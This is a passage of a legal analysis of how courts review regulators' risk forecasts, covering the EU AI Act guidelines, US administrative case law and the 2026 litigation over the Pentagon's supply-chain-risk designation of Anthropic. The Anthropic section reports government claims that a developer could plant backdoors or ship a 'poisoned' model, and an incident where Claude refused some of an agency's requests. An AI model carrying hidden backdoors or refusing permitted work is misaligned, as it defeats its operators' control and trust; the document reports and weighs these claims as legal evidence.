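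The Commission can't use its guidelines to change the law. In *Kotnik* (C-526/14, 2016), about state aid to failing banks, the Court held that the Commission must still examine exceptional circumstances that its published criteria don't cover. A provider with an unusual model could use *Kotnik* to argue that the Commission must consider its situation, even if the guidelines seem to settle the matter.

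*FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19, 2021) shows how a company can challenge guidelines it thinks are unlawful. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor retail products, and the French banking regulator announced that it would apply them. The French banking federation sued the regulator in the French courts. The Court of Justice held that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines directly, because they had no binding legal effects, but that a national court could still ask it whether they were valid. It then checked strictly whether the Banking Authority had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it, and found that it had.

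An AI provider would be less likely to go through a national court, because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. The provider would normally wait for a decision against it, then challenge that decision in the General Court and argue that the underlying guidelines misread the Act.

### The AI guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission states in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also states that it will base its enforcement on them, and an announcement of that kind limited its discretion in *Dansk Rørindustri*.

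The wording of each passage determines how firmly the Commission has committed itself. It calls the 10^23 FLOP test an "indicative criterion" and gives examples of models above that figure that are too specialised to count as general-purpose, so it could depart from the number fairly easily. It states without such qualification that providers may contest their classification by disputing a model's capabilities. If the Commission refused to consider one provider's benchmark results on the ground that Article 52(2) allows only arguments about risk, that provider would have a strong claim based on both principles.

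But the Commission's generous reading of Article 52(2) may be wrong. If the General Court adopted the narrower reading, the provider would probably lose, because companies can't have legitimate expectations that contradict a clear provision of the law. The provider would still have a good argument against a fine for the period when it followed the Commission's published view.

The Code of Practice has a different status because independent experts drafted it and companies sign it. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter sets out what a provider must do about a model with systemic risk, including forecasting when its models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the Code, but Meta refused. The AI Act lets a provider rely on an approved code to show that it complies until official technical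 standards exist. A provider that does not sign must show this by other adequate means.

The Code sets rules for companies, not for the Commission, and is not a contract between the Commission and the signatories. In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board found the Code an adequate way to comply with the Act. In separate guidelines, the Commission promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets fines.

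These statements probably give signatories some protection. If a company did exactly what the Code describes and the Commission later considered this inadequate, the company could argue that the Commission should first have revised its assessment of the Code and given every signatory time to adapt. The argument would be much weaker if the company had followed the Code only on paper, or if new evidence showed a danger nobody had considered when the Commission endorsed the Code. Signing does not protect a company from designation, because the Code covers a provider's duties, not whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

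### Explaining a departure

A US agency can announce a new policy in the same decision that applies it to a company, as long as it meets the *Fox* test. The Commission is safer if it revises its guidelines first, because a provider could claim unequal treatment if the change affected it alone. Either authority should identify the passage it is departing from, explain what has changed, and address both its earlier reasons and the company's reliance on the old position. The Commission should also explain how the provider's situation differs from others', or confirm that it will treat comparable providers the same way.

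For example, suppose an authority had announced that it would judge models by their results on standard question-and-answer tests, and then wanted to rely on a trial in which a model attacked a simulated computer network. Its decision could include this passage:

> Section 4 of our guidance states that we assess cyber capability using question-and-answer benchmarks. We depart from it here. Since we published the guidance, trials on simulated networks have shown that those benchmarks understate what models can do when they use tools over many steps. We gave the developer the trial results and 30 days to respond, and we will use the same kind of trial for comparable models. We will not penalise the developer for relying on section 4 before the date of this decision.

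### How much to promise

Detailed guidance lets a company work out whether its model is likely to face designation. If the authority has followed its guidance, that also helps it in court, because a judge can see that officials chose the method before they knew which companies it would cover. Consistency has mattered more since *Loper Bright*, because courts have traditionally been more persuaded by an agency's reading of a statute if it is thorough and has not changed. FSOC's changes of position on likelihood and cost will not help it persuade a court.

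The drawback of specific guidance is that the authority can fail to follow it, and AI evaluation changes so quickly that a detailed method might be out of date within a year. In 2023, FSOC gave a similar reason for refusing to set uniform numerical thresholds, which it feared would become obsolete as companies' activities changed.

Loose guidance is hard to breach, as the Food and Drug Administration found. But if an authority has said only that it will consider all relevant circumstances, a court has little to defer to, and the authority has to justify its whole method in each decision. The most useful compromise is probably to specify the procedure and define key terms, but leave open which evidence will be decisive.

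A general reservation of discretion won't protect an authority in court if it skips something it promised to do. FSOC's 2012 guidance allowed it to consider other channels through which a company's distress could spread, and FSOC insisted that the guidance imposed no duties, but it still lost to MetLife. The reservation let FSOC add to its analysis, but its mistake was to leave something out. A footnote in the 2023 guidance goes further, letting FSOC consider factors that it only "later determines to be risk-related".

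An authority designating AI models could adapt these ideas as follows:

> 1. We will consider the computation used to train a model, its benchmark results and any independent evaluations available to us.
> 2. We may also consider other evidence of capability, including kinds that did not exist when we published this guidance. If such evidence could affect the outcome, we will disclose it to the developer, explain why we consider it reliable, and allow at least 30 days for a response, unless a serious and immediate risk requires a shorter period.
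> 3. "Risk" in this guidance means the harm that a model's capabilities could cause. We do not promise to estimate the probability that someone will misuse the model.
> 4. We may depart from this guidance if the circumstances of a case justify it. If we do, we will identify the departure and give our reasons in the decision.

Paragraph 1 commits the authority only to evidence that it will almost always have. It does not promise an independent evaluation, which an authority short of time or staff might fail to commission. Paragraph 2 lets the authority use a new type of test without rewriting its guidance, and lets the developer challenge that test before the decision. Without the exception for urgent cases, the authority would break its promise the first time it had to act within a week.

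Paragraph 3 is there because of *MetLife*. It stops a developer from arguing that the word "risk" implies a vulnerability assessment, but has no effect if the statute requires one. An American agency that finds such a duty in its statute should delete the paragraph and do the assessment. In the EU, the Commission could use paragraph 2 only for new evidence under the existing Annex XIII criteria.

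## How US courts test an agency's forecast

Even if an agency has the power to designate a model and has followed its own guidance, it still has to defend its forecast. US judges review forecasts under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

### The State Farm checklist

The leading case concerns a 1977 Department of Transportation rule that required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The department's safety agency estimated that the rule could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99% instead, mostly of a kind that owners could detach and never use again. The agency decided that it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, so it rescinded the requirement, and insurers sued.

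The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) contains the list that judges still use. An agency normally acts arbitrarily if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

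The agency must also examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed on airbags. If drivers were going to detach their belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but it had not discussed that option at all. Lawyers defending the rescission suggested reasons, such as problems in small cars, that the agency had not given itself. The Court said that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but that this agency had to consider airbags because they were already part of the rule it was abandoning.

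The justices split 5–4 on the forecast. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency discounted the surveys because those cars would not start with the belt unfastened, and because people who had chosen such cars were unusual. The majority accepted this, since judging how far a study generalises is the agency's job, but faulted the agency for overlooking inertia. A manual belt needs fastening on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, and the agency's own studies had found that inertia helped to explain low belt use. The majority held that an agency can't justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, thought the explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". Pierce (2026) says the agency ignored an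 alternative and made a finding inconsistent with the record.

An AI agency would have much the same discretion over test results. It could treat a laboratory trial with biology students as weak or strong evidence about trained terrorists, and a court would probably accept either view if the agency explained it. The agency could not ignore a factor its own evaluators had identified as important, such as how much of the same help a search engine already provides. If its statute offered a lighter duty than full designation, such as reporting alone, the agency should explain why that would not be enough.

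### Why forecasts get more room

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court upheld a forecast about what would happen to nuclear waste over thousands of years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that buried waste would never leak. An appeals court ruled against the agency because this assumption kept real uncertainties out of every licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

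Agencies often quote that line, but O'Connor gave two other reasons for upholding the assumption. The Commission had adopted it only as one input to environmental assessments, not to choose a burial site. It had also balanced this optimistic figure with pessimistic ones, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Commission had disclosed risks such as faults in the rock, a meteor strike and people digging into the site, and its staff had estimated the probability of such events and modelled the consequences. So the most deferential case in this area involved an agency that had done the kind of analysis FSOC refused to do for MetLife.

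The limited purpose of the Commission's assumption also matters for AI. A designation that only requires a developer to test its model and report incidents resembles that assumption, since other decisions will follow before anyone loses much, whereas a designation that stops a release does not resemble it.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed a forecast made from poor data. The FCC wanted to relax limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in a local market. It predicted that the change was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. Its data showed that the number of minority-owned outlets had dipped slightly after it relaxed similar rules in the 1990s and had then risen. It had no data on ownership by women.

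The justices unanimously upheld the forecast. The FCC had admitted the gaps in its data, asked the public for better data several times, and received nothing that showed likely harm. A campaign group had submitted two studies, and the FCC had explained why it read them differently. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies.

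This makes the request for information one of the most valuable documents in an AI agency's file. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. If an agency asks a developer for the results of its misuse tests and gets no answer, it can rely on the evidence it has. *Prometheus* helps an agency much less if it never asked, or if it received detailed evidence and did not respond to it, as MetLife accused FSOC of doing.

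Kavanaugh went further in a 2025 case about an 88-mile railway that a group of Utah counties wanted to build to carry crude oil. The federal rail regulator had approved the railway after an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court vacated the approval because the report had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed. Kavanaugh's majority opinion treated the report's level of detail, and which effects were significant, as matters for the agency's predictive and scientific judgment, which courts should not "micromanage". Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the regulator could not lawfully have rejected the railway over those effects.

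An agency defending an AI designation would cite this ruling, but it may not help much. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the majority's explanation that the environmental statute is "purely procedural", meaning that it requires an agency to study effects but does not dictate what the agency then decides. A designation, by contrast, imposes duties on a company. Columbia Law School (2025) expects courts to keep applying the ordinary standard when a challenger argues that an agency failed to consider relevant factors or explain its decision, as MetLife argued.

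How each side describes the dispute also matters more after the ruling. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), points out that since *Loper Bright*, whether judges call a question one of law or one of discretion can decide the case. The *Seven County* majority spent only a few sentences on that choice. A developer would therefore say its case is about what "systemic risk" means, while the agency would say it is about how dangerous the model is.

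### How much risk is enough

Two older cases concern the amount of evidence an agency needs before it acts on a danger that it cannot prove.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline, using its power over fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The additives' manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove that lead from cars had made people ill. Nobody could prove that, because people also absorb lead from food, water and paint. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit upheld the order five to four.

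Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can justify action, just as a large chance of lesser harm can. The court did not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect because the statute was meant to prevent harm, the evidence was at the edge of scientific knowledge, and an expert official had made the decision. The EPA could rely on many studies that were each inconclusive but pointed the same way, though it could not act on hunches. Congress approved this approach in 1977, when it amended the law to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

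*Ethyl* is the best authority for an agency that wants to designate an AI model before anyone has misused it, but it has limits. It is an appeals court decision, Judge Wright tied his reasoning to a precautionary statute, and the EPA had found a significant risk of harm.

Four years later, the Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, set a minimum standard for such findings. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to treat cancer-causing substances as having no known safe level, and so to set their limits as low as industry could manage. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the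 evidence of harm even at the old limit was "sketchy at best".

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could regulate. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapours containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote to strike down OSHA's benzene limit, but he did so because he thought Congress had delegated too much power.

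After the ruling, workers waited seven years for the stricter limit. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, with an estimate that working for 45 years at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, far above Stevens's one in a thousand. But OSHA also found that it could produce the estimate once a court required it.

Stevens's numbers can't be applied directly to AI. He was describing the risk to one person, in a setting where a regulator can eventually count the deaths. The feared AI disaster is a single event that affects many people at once. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that somebody causes a million deaths amounts to one expected death a year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to a thousand. Under *Ethyl*, a court would take the severity into account. But an agency that can multiply by any harm it imagines will never need evidence about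 probability, and a developer could use the Benzene case to argue against that approach. OSHA's reasoning that any exposure to a carcinogen is too much closely resembles the argument that any help with a weapon is too much.

### Forecasts that the record contradicts

Courts also stop deferring to an agency when its own evidence contradicts its forecast. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, has decided several such cases, and three of them apply easily to AI.

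In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), manufacturers challenged the EPA's designation of MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, as a high-risk pollutant. The EPA had relied partly on a general computer model of how gases spread, and the manufacturers objected that MDI does not behave like a gas at ordinary temperatures. The court held that an agency may use an imperfect model as long as it bears a rational relationship to what it is supposed to represent. An AI developer could make the same objection if an agency used a general benchmark, such as a multiple-choice chemistry exam, to predict whether novices could carry out a synthesis. The agency would need to explain why exam results predict laboratory success.

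In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the agency had to project annual production of fuel from grasses, wood and similar material, because refiners had to buy that amount or pay. It had projected millions of gallons for both 2010 and 2011, and refiners had been able to buy none. It then projected 8.65 million gallons for 2012, explaining that it wanted to encourage the industry's growth. The court rejected the projection because Congress had asked for a neutral estimate. The Benzene case lets an agency lean towards caution because it involved a different statute. A clause about what a model "could" do leaves room for cautious assumptions, as long as the agency states which ones are cautious and why.

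*Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014) concerned captioned telephones for people with hearing loss. The FCC paid companies for the captions and feared that people who did not need them were using them. It refused to pay for calls on phones that customers got free or for less than $75, but it had no real evidence that free phones led to such misuse. The court held that courts should defer to an agency's predictive judgment only if it rests on "some logic and evidence". The FCC's theory was sensible, so the case shows that common sense about incentives is not enough by itself.

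### Forecasts about national security

Courts usually defer more to the government on security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose its American business. Congress feared that China would use the app to collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. TikTok argued that this was unlikely because China had better ways to spy. The Court found that the government's prediction was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used the app in that way. It did not rely on the classified evidence the government had offered.

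An AI agency would find this ruling encouraging, because it too would be predicting misuse that had not happened. But the Court was reviewing a law under the First Amendment, and Congress had made the prediction after years of hearings and negotiations with the company. An official who designates a model after a few weeks has a weaker claim to deference.

The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies are a better comparison because an executive department makes them. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a phone maker, which would have stopped Americans from investing in the company. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March 2021. He found that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and that the technologies were ordinary for a consumer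 electronics company, and he doubted that weighty security interests were at stake. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list that May instead of continuing to defend the listing.

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, lost a similar case in July 2025. By then Congress had replaced the definition with a broader one that covers companies contributing to China's policy of combining civilian and military industry. The Pentagon had also withdrawn its first listing of Hesai and issued another with a fuller explanation. Judge Paul Friedman interpreted the statute himself, as *Loper Bright* requires, and then found substantial evidence that Hesai met the definition. Hesai appealed to the D.C. Circuit, whose ruling would carry more weight than either district judge's.

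Both listings depended on present facts, such as a company's connections to a ministry, which a judge can check as easily as in any other case. The TikTok case concerned what a foreign government might do. An agency that designates an AI model should therefore expect courts to defer most to its judgments about the intentions of hostile groups and states, and least to its claim that its testers used the right version of the model. The Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic raised the same question of how much courts should defer to an ordinary factual claim that the government labels a security matter.

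### Does MetLife fit?

No Supreme Court decision requires every agency to estimate the probability of the harm it is trying to prevent. In *MetLife*, Judge Collyer's ruling on vulnerability rested on FSOC's promise to assess it, and holding an agency to its published method is ordinary *State Farm* review. If *MetLife* required every agency to estimate a probability, it would depart from this line of Supreme Court cases and be hard to reconcile with *Prometheus*.

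It is harder to say whether Judge Collyer was right to demand projected losses. The court in *Sorenson* similarly insisted on logic and evidence, and MetLife had submitted contrary loss estimates that FSOC needed to answer. But she also expected FSOC to trace how the damage would spread from firm to firm. After the 2025 railway ruling, another judge might well find that level of detail excessive for a prediction about a financial panic.

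If a statute covers models that "could pose a threat", the word "could" should require less than "will endanger", and *Ethyl* did not require probable harm even under "will endanger". But "could" must still exclude some models. Almost any capable model could contribute to a disaster through a long enough chain of accidents, and a reading that covered them all would invite the nondelegation objection on which Rehnquist based his vote in 1980. Courts would most likely require the agency to describe a realistic route to the harm and give evidence for each step.

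An agency can explain its forecast without giving a percentage. For biological weapons, it could start with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make them in the early 1990s, failed, and killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. That history is evidence that such groups exist and that lack of skill has stopped at least one of them. The agency could then use trials with novices to estimate how much of the missing skill a model supplies. It might conclude only that the chance of an attempt in the next decade is "low but not remote", yet a court could follow the reasoning and a developer could dispute particular steps.

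### Signs of a forecast that will fail

Some weaknesses are visible in a draft designation before anyone sues:

- The reasoning would read the same with another model's name in it. If the agency has not designated comparable models, the developer will ask why.
- "Could" appears at every step and no step has a source. Five uncertain steps, each with an even chance, leave about a 3% chance that the whole sequence happens, so a series of plausible claims can add up to an implausible one.
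- The agency tested a version without safeguards and discusses the risk to the public as if everyone could use that version. Testing without safeguards is defensible if the statute is about capability, or if the agency explains how people would remove them.
- The agency's own evaluators reported that they could not tell whether the model helped, and the decision describes the same trial as showing a serious risk.
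- The developer submitted a study that found little effect, and the decision lists it among the materials received without discussing it.
- The estimate of danger rose after officials had announced that they would designate the model, and no new evidence arrived in between.
- The decision cites classified evidence for something that the agency could have shown in public, such as a score on an ordinary coding test.

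If an agency's forecast lacks sources, the agency can fix it by adding them before it decides, provided the evidence exists. A forecast that contradicts the agency's own experts is much harder to repair, because the contradiction is already in the record and the agency would have to explain openly why it disagrees with them.

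## How two US courts judged the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A federal district judge in California set one aside in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. No other US court appears to have reviewed a risk designation of an AI developer.

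### The contract dispute

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Under those terms, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

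That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

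The Pentagon objected to a private company ruling out lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were understandable, but that his other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position on practical grounds, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of the technology. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the government.

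Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that "this decision is final."

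The paperwork followed on Monday 2 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers of information technology. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older one after a foreign intelligence service put malware on classified military networks through a USB drive. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

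| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
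| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Hegseth stated for both designations that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Government lawyers conceded that no statute let him forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, so that part of his post failed with little argument.

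### What "supply chain risk" means

In his memo, Michael treated Anthropic's contract terms as an "operational veto" and concluded that they met the definition in section 3252. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that they did not. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and defended them in public. The Senate report on the law describes counterfeit parts and malicious code.

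In court, the government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements showed it might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the statements would indicate a risk of sabotage. She reasoned that the statute would place no real limit on the Secretary if a supplier became a potential adversary by insisting on a contract term.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, found a supply chain risk in the way Anthropic trains Claude, according to a practitioners' summary in the National Law Review. Anthropic trains in restrictions that stop the model from performing certain tasks, and the majority held that this "manipulates" the product's design and operation. On this reading, section 4713 covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under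 section 3252, whose wording points more clearly to hostility. Because the two courts were interpreting different definitions, they disagreed less about the law than the results suggest.

The two courts described the restrictions differently. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage terms were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit relied on what training does to the model. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can train a model to refuse some requests and prohibit others by contract. But a developer whose limits were only contractual would have a stronger argument than Anthropic had in the D.C. Circuit.

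Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, quotes her opinion. She thought Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, so she gave it a similar meaning. She also objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition,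 which these quotations contradict.)

Each side has a good textual argument. The word "maliciously" adds little if a supplier can meet the definition by changing a product's function without malice. But the statute uses "manipulate" again in the phrase "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" to describe the effect on the product, and a supplier can deny somebody a function for respectable reasons. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older law said "an adversary".

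The majority's reading is broad. The National Law Review's summary notes that it could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that can push updates to its product. Defenders of the ruling could answer that the Secretary must still find exclusion necessary for national security, which would be hard to show in a dispute over payment.

### The evidence for the forecast

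Michael's memo said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt somebody had crossed one of its red lines. He described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

The record contained no evidence of how Anthropic could do any of this. The company submitted detailed declarations that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users type. It can change Claude's behaviour only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

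The government then changed its forecast. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. That theory is more plausible, because Pentagon testers might miss a hidden behaviour and a company with strong moral objections to certain uses might be tempted to build one in. But Lin pointed out that many suppliers of military software could do the same, so the theory did not explain why Anthropic was riskier than the others.

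The government also cited two incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Lin found no sign of sabotage in either incident. She concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, because of what it had said.

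Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, a supplier manipulates a product whenever it trains in a restriction that the government doesn't want. The government therefore had much less to predict, since it no longer mattered whether anyone would act in secret. Nobody disputed that Anthropic restricts what Claude does. The remaining question was how much those restrictions mattered to military operations, and the majority held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology.

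### Reasons written after the announcement

Under *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), an agency must give its genuine reasons for an important decision, and a court can reject a pretext. An agency head may still start with a preference, as the Supreme Court said in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), where the agency had taken six weeks to reconsider its position.

Anthropic's case moved much faster. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the determination a day later. Every document supporting the designation dated from those two days or from the lawsuit, except a vendor's report of 26 February. That report came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks in it. No agency had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic in several years of working with the company.

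Lin also found that the Pentagon had not behaved as if it believed its own warning. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which implied that the company was essential to national security. Michael had told Amodei that a deal was close just after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Later that spring, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly started using it. Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and that it was unlawful retaliation for speech under the First Amendment, citing posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology.

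The government argued that it would have stopped negotiating with Anthropic if it had wanted to punish the company's speech. Lin thought officials might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's account. It found that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, had kept pursuing a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI, and had excluded the company because it refused the contract term.

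Michael's memo supports both readings. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. If he had left out the second point, the government would have had a much stronger defence in California. The government also tried to rely on an internal memo in that case, in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon, but the press published it on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation.

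### Less intrusive measures

At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude and that the designation did unnecessary damage to the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's determination included the required finding, but Lin saw no discussion of alternatives in the record or in his six identical letters to Congress. In court, the government said that ordinary procurement powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and Lin thought the ordinary rules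 seemed to cover it.

Lin also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk, which was another procedural error. Pentagon regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic over the contract, did it instead. The government replied that a reorganisation had moved AI risk assessments to his office and that any errors were harmless. Lin rejected both arguments, because nobody had amended the regulation and a more complete analysis might have changed Hegseth's mind.

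The D.C. Circuit upheld the equivalent finding under section 4713. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of checking Claude's use system by system. It was also sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation. It reasoned that cancelling the contract and giving the same security reasons would have caused the same stigma, and investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion.

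Lin had given little weight to evidence of Anthropic's growth because her preliminary injunction of 26 March had put most of the measures against it on hold. But the injunction did not lift the section 4713 designation, so the company had grown while part of the exclusion remained in force.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it sued. Lin held that this violated due process. A hearing would have been useful, because the memo's main claim rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic deploys Claude, and the company's engineers could have corrected it.

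She relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision of 18 August 2026 in Hesai's appeal. That court had held that the Pentagon had to notify Hesai, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before labelling it a Chinese military company, unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for speed. Because the errors were only procedural, the court sent the listing back without cancelling it.

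Five weeks later, the same court held that Anthropic was entitled only to a hearing after the decision, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest" under section 4713. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government's best reply is that new purchases and new uses by contractors could still add to the risk during those months.

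The later hearing took some time. Anthropic had 30 days to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon confirmed the designation in early June. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained that officials should have told it sooner.

### National security

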